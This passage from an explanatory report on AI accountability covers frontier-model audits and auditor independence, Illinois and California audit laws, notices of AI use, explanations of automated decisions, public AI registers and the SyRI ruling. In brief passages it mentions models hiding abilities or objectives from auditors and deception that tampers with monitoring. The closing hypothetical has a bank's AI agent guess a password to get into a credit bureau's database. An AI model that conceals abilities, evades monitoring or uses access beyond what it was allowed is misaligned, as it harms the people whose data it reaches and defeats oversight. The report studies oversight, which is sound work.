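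An audit covers more than a test. A test might show whether a model can write malicious code. An auditor would also find out whether the developer ran its own test as promised, what it did about the result, and whether customers are using the version it tested.

### An audit step by step

Developer A, the hypothetical company with annual revenue of $600 million, will need an audit in Illinois from 2028. Before testing begins, A and its auditor need a standard to audit against. A's own frontier safety framework is the obvious candidate, because it fits A's models and A has a legal duty to follow it. But A wrote the framework and may have promised little in it. An outside standard would treat all developers alike and let readers compare them, if a detailed enough one existed. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy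 group that worked on the state bills, names NIST's voluntary 2023 risk management framework as the only generally recognised one. The auditor could also write its own criteria, which can keep up with new risks, though A could fairly object that it didn't know them in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a company's claims are true and to judge its practices against its policies, the law and industry best practice.

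Someone has to choose and pay the auditor. If the developer does both, the process is quick, taxpayers pay nothing, and the developer can pick a firm that understands its models. But that firm has an incentive to be lenient, because it will want the developer's business next year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, provided it can tell which auditors are competent. Government staff could also do the audits themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough experts, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Few organisations have every skill an audit needs, so a lead auditor would hire specialists in fields such as biology or computer security and take responsibility for the whole audit.

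The contract between the developer and the auditor should settle what the auditor may see, keep and publish, and who resolves disputes. The developer will want to protect its secrets, and the auditor will want to follow up unexpected leads. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditing standards provide.

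The auditor should write down its questions, measures and pass marks before testing starts. Otherwise it could easily settle on a pass mark that A has already met. The auditor can then rerun a sample of A's own evaluations, interview staff, and confirm that the model under test is the one A sells. Using the same procedure for every company makes their results comparable but also lets them prepare, so the auditor also needs time for unscripted attacks. A should not keep the test questions or train on them. To detect a breach, the auditor can plant a distinctive string of text in the questions and later check whether A's model has learned it.

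The audited company should see the draft report because auditors make factual mistakes, but each extra round of comments gives the company another chance to soften the wording. Brundage and colleagues would limit comments to set points in the process and keep a record of the company's objections. The board and sometimes a regulator would then get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

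The last step, follow-up, is easy to neglect. Each finding needs a deadline and someone to check later whether A fixed the problem. The conclusions also go out of date, since a developer may change its filters or give a model new tools within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, looking again after each major release or serious incident, and monitoring the deployed system automatically. A certificate would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. This would cost more than an annual visit, and the auditor would have to decide which of A's many small updates matter.

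### How much the auditor can see

In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues compared the kinds of access auditors can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as a customer does. This is cheap, reveals few of the developer's secrets and often needs no permission. In the loan case, it would be enough to reveal the lower scores for recent movers, if the auditor thought to vary the address.

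Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testers find only the failures they happen to trigger and learn little about the causes. These testers also can't examine the model separately from the rest of the product. If a filter blocks dangerous answers, they can't tell whether the model would give them without it.

With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal settings and activations and can modify the model. This makes the search for failures more efficient, because the auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and use those calculations to guide the search towards an input that makes the model fail. The auditor can also briefly retrain a copy to check whether the model still has an ability it refuses to show. Grey-box access opens only some of the internals. In the hidden-objective experiment described earlier, the only team that failed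 was the one without access to the model's internals or training data.

Neither kind of access would reveal that Developer A ran ten evaluations and published only the three most flattering. An auditor would need A's records to discover that. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Brundage and colleagues add staff interviews, minutes of decisions and accounts of how the company used its computers. Unexplained computing time in those accounts could reveal an undisclosed training run.

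Access to records and staff is probably the most valuable of the three kinds of access for holding a company to account, because it can show what the company knew and who made the decisions. An auditor with a small budget may learn more from a log of internal incidents than from the model's billions of numerical settings, which nobody can fully interpret. But an auditor who sees only records has to trust that they describe the model correctly.

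Developers object that deeper access could lead to leaks of models worth billions of dollars. Companies negotiating a merger handle a comparable risk by letting small "clean teams" read confidential files under strict conditions, and an AI auditor could likewise work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. An auditor can also run calculations on a model's internals remotely, without holding a copy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

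### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest level the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to deceive it. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test models and would gain from more auditing.

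| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
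| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

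Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They count the evaluation organisation METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They developed AAL-4 with arms control in mind, since the United States and China might one day need to verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

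The costs are loose guesses, as the paper acknowledges, but they suggest that cost is a poor reason to avoid the lower levels. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would take about 0.17% of Developer A's annual revenue. The staff time and access that auditors need may be a larger burden.

The paper is most useful in explaining how an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. A developer has many models, including internal versions with wider permissions than the public product, and an auditor may examine only the safest one. The developer may change a setting after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. An attacker may be able to copy the model from a poorly guarded research server even if the public interface is well protected. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. That is a large job, and an auditor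 with three weeks should report on one system and make clear that the conclusion applies only to that system.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. An embedded evaluator can watch a release decision as managers make it, whereas an annual auditor has to reconstruct the decision from meeting minutes and people's memories. This arrangement could come close to AAL-3, but only if the evaluators stay for years and can examine whatever they choose.

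Evaluators may start to think like the people they work alongside. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the finance professor David Beim reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision and found its staff too deferential to the banks. The Dutch oversight boards discussed earlier had the same problem. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having another organisation pay them.

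Evaluators also need the right to publish their findings, or at least to take unwelcome ones to a regulator, without the company's permission. Without that right, they are closer to consultants. Both promises are voluntary, as is the White House Accord's commitment to hire an external auditor. A company that changes its mind can therefore narrow evaluators' access unless a contract prevents it.

### Illinois's annual audits

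Illinois is the first state to make frontier developers hire an auditor. The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual audit of whether the developer complies with the act, together with an assessment of its internal controls.

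The Illinois General Assembly's bill requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess whether the developer has given named senior staff enough power to carry out the rules. The report lists the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methods, and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it. Financial auditing has a similar signature rule, and Brundage and colleagues cite research in that field which found that signing improves the work.

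The auditor can demand all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The text mentions materials but not the model, so an auditor that wants to run its own tests may have to argue that they are necessary. If it loses that argument, it will have to rely on documents without having used the model.

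Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The law sets no minimum safety standard, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company with weak safeguards complies fully. But the audit should expose a company that skips a test it promised in its own framework, which no outsider can reliably catch today.

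A developer that fails to get its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the National Law Review. For Developer A, the first penalty could be about the same as the price of a thorough audit, so the fine alone may not persuade it. People would also notice if it skipped the audit, because they will be looking for the report.

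Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the duty with the EU's Digital Services Act, which already requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. The law firm warns its clients that an audit report could guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. The advice is sensible for a client, but it shows a drawback of using audits for accountability. A company that commissions an audit will want a blander report the more a candid one could hurt it.

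The Illinois bill also lets developers comply by following a federal law instead, but only if the state has designated that law as equivalent and it requires independent audits at least about as strict as the bill's.

### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require frontier developers to have an audit, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about who may carry one out.

SB 813 allows auditors to be designated as "independent verification organizations". According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028, along with procedures for suspending an organisation that misleads the state or has a conflict of interest. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts and remain free of control by the companies they assess. The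 auditors may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards. Designated organisations must report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that are relevant to their independence.

No developer has to use one of these organisations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still want to, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. This seems a fair balance, since developers get some credit for submitting to scrutiny and a victim can still show that the audit missed something.

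AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting these audits in California. They must disclose the standards they use and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. In their reports, they must list anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. They must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the full text.

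The law's independence rules prohibit auditors from evaluating systems they helped build. Someone who worked for a developer in the past 12 months can't audit the matters they were responsible for there. The rule on auditors going to work for the developer is weaker. It bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on independence and report contents.

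At a committee hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature". She argued that there are no objective standards for judging AI auditors and that a register without them would create distrust, Citizen Portal reported. She had a point, since the final law requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The register also includes a notice that listing is not an endorsement, which many customers will probably overlook. But the working groups under SB 813 should produce criteria a year before registration becomes compulsory, and a public list with a complaints procedure is better than no list.

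The dates are less well coordinated between states. Illinois's first audits will begin a year before California's register has to open, when California's criteria will have only just been published, if they are out at all. The first auditors will therefore largely set their own standards. Virginia may add a licensing scheme. A 2026 law there required a state commission to recommend legislation, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

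### What earlier audits achieved

The best-known evidence that an outside audit can change an AI product comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender-classification programs from three named companies on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

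| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, did worse than all three. This is good evidence, though not proof, that publicity led the named companies to improve. Amazon and Kairos might have been improving too, since there were no earlier results to compare. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their systems to them.

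Raji and Buolamwini needed no permission to test the programs, because anyone could buy access to them. Each photograph had a right answer, and the result was a single error rate that embarrassed the companies and that they knew how to improve. An outsider checking a frontier developer's claim about biological weapons has none of these advantages, since they can't safely test the claim in public or reduce it to a simple error rate. Naming companies and testing them again in the same way is still valuable.

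New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

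In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13. The 373 employers whose audits weren't found didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, which is the problem the title refers to.

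The city's enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the office of the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had found one instance of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

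Illinois is less exposed to the first of these problems. Its tests are numerical, only a handful of companies can meet them, and each must register with the state from 2027, so a missing audit report will be obvious. A developer close to the compute threshold could still claim to be below it, and outsiders would find that hard to check. Weak enforcement is just as much a problem in Illinois. If no state official has the skill to read an audit report critically, the state will struggle to tell a poor report from a good one.

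### Who pays the auditor

Even a mature profession like financial auditing can fail when auditors depend on their clients. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a strict separation of auditing from consulting.

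Not all of the financial rules transfer easily. One common safeguard treats an auditor's independence as doubtful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, so a specialist firm that audited all of them and had no other clients would break both limits. The firm could take on other work to reduce each company's share, or regulators could set a higher limit, but a higher limit would weaken the rule.

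Evaluators can depend on developers for more than payment. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. Few nonprofits could have paid for that computing themselves. An evaluator may also go easy on a developer in order to be invited back.

Illinois prohibits auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules remove the most obvious incentives for a favorable audit, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

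An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and changed this arrangement for about half. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some readings rechecked. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Rechecking would be harder for an AI audit, where much of the report is judgement, though another team could repeat the tests.

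A central fund looks like the most promising remedy for frontier AI too. Illinois already charges large developers fees to fund its programme, and if the law were changed, a similar levy could pay auditors assigned by the state. Brundage and colleagues called for progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, before the practice of developers paying their own auditors becomes hard to change.

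Strict independence rules would, however, shrink an already small pool of auditors. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for a developer and still own its shares, which may be hard to sell if the company is private. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company, but letting former employees who disclose their holdings do narrow technical jobs under them. That is reasonable for a few years. The longer-term answer is to train more auditors, and steady demand from laws such as Illinois's should encourage that.

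### The risk of false reassurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions. Financial auditors call part of this problem the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. The gap would be wider in AI, because few readers could tell a three-week review from a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which the auditor finds "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A newspaper could easily shorten that to "auditors find model safe", even though a better-equipped tester with another week might have found the ability.

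Auditors can also end up checking that procedures exist rather than whether they work. It is easier to confirm that a developer has an incident policy than to find out whether an engineer would dare to use it just before a launch. A related risk is that regulators delegate checks to the company being checked. They had left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

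It would help if audit reports stated their level of assurance on the front page and had an expiry date. A bank choosing a model for its customer agent should first read the part of the report on what the auditor did not examine. If that part is missing or very short, the report is probably better evidence of the auditor's shortcomings than of the model's quality.

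## Informing people affected by an AI system

Frameworks, system cards and audit reports mostly serve regulators and specialists. A shopkeeper who is refused a bank loan needs information about that one decision. Laws and government policies now offer people affected by AI three kinds of information: notice that an organisation is using AI, an explanation of a particular decision, and a public list of the AI systems that government bodies run.

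### Notice that AI is in use

In the EU, the main duty to give notice comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains four separate obligations. One product can trigger several of them, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* points out.

| Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or other interactive system | Design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
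| Provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text | Put a machine-readable mark in the output | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer of a system that reads emotions or sorts people by biometric traits | Tell the people exposed to it | August 2, 2026 |
| Deployer that publishes deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI produced or altered the content; text is exempt after human review under editorial responsibility | August 2, 2026 |

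The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and gave older generators the extra four months. That period ended on December 2, so all four obligations now apply. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the obligations cover systems whether or not the Act classes them as high-risk, and national authorities enforce them. The EU AI Office generally enforces them instead when the same company made both the product and the general-purpose model behind it.

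The provider of the bank's customer agent could meet the first obligation by opening every chat with the line "You are talking to an AI system". The notice has to be clear and arrive no later than the first exchange. Guidelines from July 2026 leave little room to argue that users obviously know they are talking to an AI system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. They allow exceptions for standard editing such as spelling correction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, as the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states. The legal duties don't depend on the guidelines.

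Notices often fail to reach the people who need them. Someone who makes a deepfake to commit fraud won't label it, and a machine-readable mark can disappear when somebody takes a screenshot. Viewers may then assume that the unlabeled picture is real. A company can also write a notice that is accurate but useless, such as a sentence in its terms of service about using AI "to improve our services". Other companies may give no notice at all, as the study of New York City's hiring law suggested.

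Article 50 does little for the shopkeeper, who never chats with the scoring model or sees anything it generates. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires the bank to disclose a fully automated refusal. The AI Act will also require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but the Omnibus postponed that duty to December 2, 2027. For now, bank customers have a weaker right to be told that an AI system advised their loan officer than to be told that they are talking to a chatbot.

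### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosing the use of AI can reduce people's trust in an organisation. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this effect with more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises the results for the University of Arizona, where both researchers work. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

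Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust also fell when disclosure was compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to people seeing work done with AI as less legitimate. According to their abstract, the effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

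Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This gives people a reason to disclose only if they expect to be found out. Suppose a professor loses 16% of students' trust by disclosing and 24% (a hypothetical figure) if a student discovers it. Staying silent then loses less trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 16/24, or about 67%. Many people who use AI for writing or grading probably think their chance is lower than that.

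Disclosing the use of AI can reduce trust, so a purely voluntary system penalises organisations that disclose it. A legal duty to disclose can't remove that loss, but if someone checks compliance, it spreads the loss across competitors and makes staying silent riskier. Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content make checking easier because an outsider can look for them without the user's cooperation.

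Lower trust is a poor argument for dropping notices, because the experiments measured how much people trusted someone, not whether that person deserved it. Students who had assumed that the professor read every essay learned something relevant and lowered their trust accordingly. But if the software grades more consistently than a tired professor, some of the lost trust is a mistake, which a bare "AI" label doesn't correct. A better notice would also include what the AI did, who checked the result and how to object.

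Such a notice may not restore trust, since the reassurance about human review failed to do so in the experiments. Results for news are more mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of how detailed disclosures affect news readers, found that only some disclosures created this dilemma, and describes a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the article. Nobody yet knows whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

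### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The person sends a request to the organisation, which normally has a month to answer. If the answer is inadequate, they can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

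Organisations can avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by saying that a person, such as a bank's loan officer, made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit bureau. It ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. A company that calculates such scores therefore can't avoid the rules by leaving the final decision to its customer.

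The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) mainly concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment, and the company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed very good credit, contradicting the refusal.

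The Court held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced their result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if the model is complicated, the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it could be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

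An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked whether the explanation was true. The Court of Justice gave priority to an explanation she could understand, but a clear explanation can be false, and the person who receives it may have no way to find out.

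The judgment partly addresses this problem with its rule on trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria's law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance like this.

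Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It covers most systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring. People who are significantly affected by a decision, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it will mainly be used for decisions that aren't solely automated.

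It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. The article took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Omnibus does not name it among the postponed provisions. But the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk apply only from December 2, 2027, so a bank could argue that the right covers no systems until then.

### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose that the shopkeeper applied to borrow €20,000 and scored 540 against a cut-off of 600. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Asked for an explanation, the bank could write:

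> CreditSense 4 assessed your application using a gradient-boosted machine learning model with more than 200 variables. Your score did not meet our lending requirements.

This names the algorithm but gives the shopkeeper nothing to correct or contest. A useful letter would be closer to this:

> We refused your application because you scored 540 and we require 600. We based the score on your income, your debts, the size of the loan and your payment record. Your payment record lowered it most. We could see only seven months of payments, because the credit bureau opened a new file when you moved. With three years of on-time payments, you would have scored 625 and we would have approved the loan. You can send us records from your previous address and ask an employee to reconsider.

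The bank can write the second letter without understanding the model's internal workings. It reruns the application several times, changing one thing each time.

| Change to the application | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | Refused |
| Income 10% higher | 555 | Refused |
| Loan of €10,000 instead of €20,000 | 580 | Refused |
| Loan of €5,000 instead of €20,000 | 605 | Approved |
| Three years of payments on file | 625 | Approved |

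Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017 and called it a counterfactual explanation. The weakness of these explanations is that several may be true, and the bank chooses which one to give. It could truthfully tell the shopkeeper that a €5,000 loan would have been approved, and not mention the missing records. A fair explanation should therefore start with whatever lowered the score most, especially if the data may be wrong or incomplete. The bank also has to keep the version of the model it used, because the same changes might produce different scores after an update.

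### Registers of public systems

An explanation reaches one person after a decision, while a public register lets anyone find out which systems a government runs before they have a dispute with it. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. Under the EU AI Act, certain high-risk systems must go into an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the entries for systems on the high-risk list that their providers consider low-risk. Providers must still document that assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

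Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025 to meet a government commitment to transparency. Each entry gives a system's purpose, main users, stage of development, data sources and developer. A separate directive, in place since 2019, requires federal agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete register of 409 systems from 42 federal bodies. They counted what the entries reported and coded what the descriptions conveyed about data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgement. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, 44% were still in development, and 24.4%, or about 100, had no specified data practices.

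A tool that only employees use can still affect the public. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Its entry hardly mentions how officers review the flags. A traveller can't tell from the entry whether a flag is only a hint to the officer or triggers a mandatory check.

The entries rarely explained how employees learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures, and many didn't mention uncertainty. Das and colleagues also found few completed impact assessments. They cite separate research which found that only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had a publicly available assessment.

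Some systems may be missing from the register. Most of the federal government's more than 200 departments and agencies do not appear in it, though some may have no AI to report. Chinook, a tool that the immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, is not listed by name despite widespread concerns about it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it might appear under another name, but an applicant who has read about Chinook in the news would still not find it.

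The study examined only the register's entries, not the systems themselves, so an entry that omits training doesn't prove that employees had none. The register is useful for some purposes. For example, it shows that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems, which could help a parliamentary committee ask about dependence on one company. It is much less useful to someone with a complaint, a problem Das and colleagues call "visibility without contestability". Departments could fix part of this problem by adding to each entry what happens after the system flags someone, who can override it, and where to complain.

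### The SyRI case

Knowing that a system exists helps little if outsiders cannot examine it, as the Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) shows. SyRI combined records from public bodies on matters such as work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, then flagged people to be investigated for possible fraud involving benefits, taxes or labour law. The authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The law authorising SyRI was public, but the risk model and its indicators were secret, and the government did not automatically tell people that it had flagged them.

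Civil rights organisations sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The government argued that fraudsters could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection if it published the indicators. That is a reasonable argument against publishing every threshold, but the state didn't give the court verifiable information about the model either, so the judges couldn't confirm its description of how SyRI worked.

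In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and too hard to check to justify the intrusion. The judges were concerned that SyRI might discriminate, particularly in the neighbourhoods where the authorities used it, and that nobody could verify whether it did, but they did not find that it had discriminated against anyone. The government did not appeal, and the use of SyRI ended.

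The claimants won without proving how the model worked. The court in effect counted the state's secrecy against it, which is sensible when only one side holds the evidence. Government departments that want to keep a model confidential therefore have a strong reason to let a court or an independent body inspect it.

### Using an explanation without help

A good explanation lets people take some steps on their own, without a lawyer. The shopkeeper can send the missing payment records, correct a wrong income figure or ask for an employee to review the decision. These steps may be all that most people want.

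Challenging a company that refuses to explain is much harder. CK won a ruling in October 2019 that later became final. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had supplied nothing new since the ruling. CK went back to court with a lawyer. The Court of Justice answered the Vienna court's questions in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and left that court to finish the case. The phone contract would have cost her €120 a year, and companies know that few people would fight so long over that amount.

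One person's explanation also can't reveal a pattern. The shopkeeper's letter mentions a new file after a move, which could be an isolated mistake. If an advocacy group collected 200 such letters and found the same reason in 60, it would have good grounds to ask the regulator to investigate. The group would still need the regulator to obtain the bank's full figures, because people who contact an advocacy group aren't a random sample of applicants.

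Unions have already supported cases of this kind. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud took the company to court in Amsterdam with help from the App Drivers and Couriers Union and the group Worker Info Exchange. In 2023 the appeal court found that human involvement in the decisions had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain them. A driver acting alone would have struggled to establish what Uber's employees did.

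The GDPR lets people authorise a nonprofit to complain or sue on their behalf, and a complaint to a data protection authority is normally free. The authority can demand all the information it needs from the company, so the person complaining doesn't have to prove how the model works. But the authority needs the staff and the will to investigate, and CK's case shows that even an order to explain may achieve nothing if another public body won't enforce it. Explanation letters could at least include the authority's contact details and state that a nonprofit can represent the recipient.

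## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who speak up

The shopkeeper at least knows that the bank refused the loan. Many other failures of AI systems go unnoticed by the people they affect, especially when they happen while a developer is training or testing a model. Outsiders then depend on the developer to report the failure, or on an employee willing to speak up.

### From detection to published lessons

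Suppose the bank's customer agent is looking for a missing payment, guesses a password and gets into the credit bureau's database. Someone or something has to detect the incident before the rest of the reporting procedure can happen. The bank's monitoring software might flag the login, or the bureau's security staff might notice an unfamiliar user.

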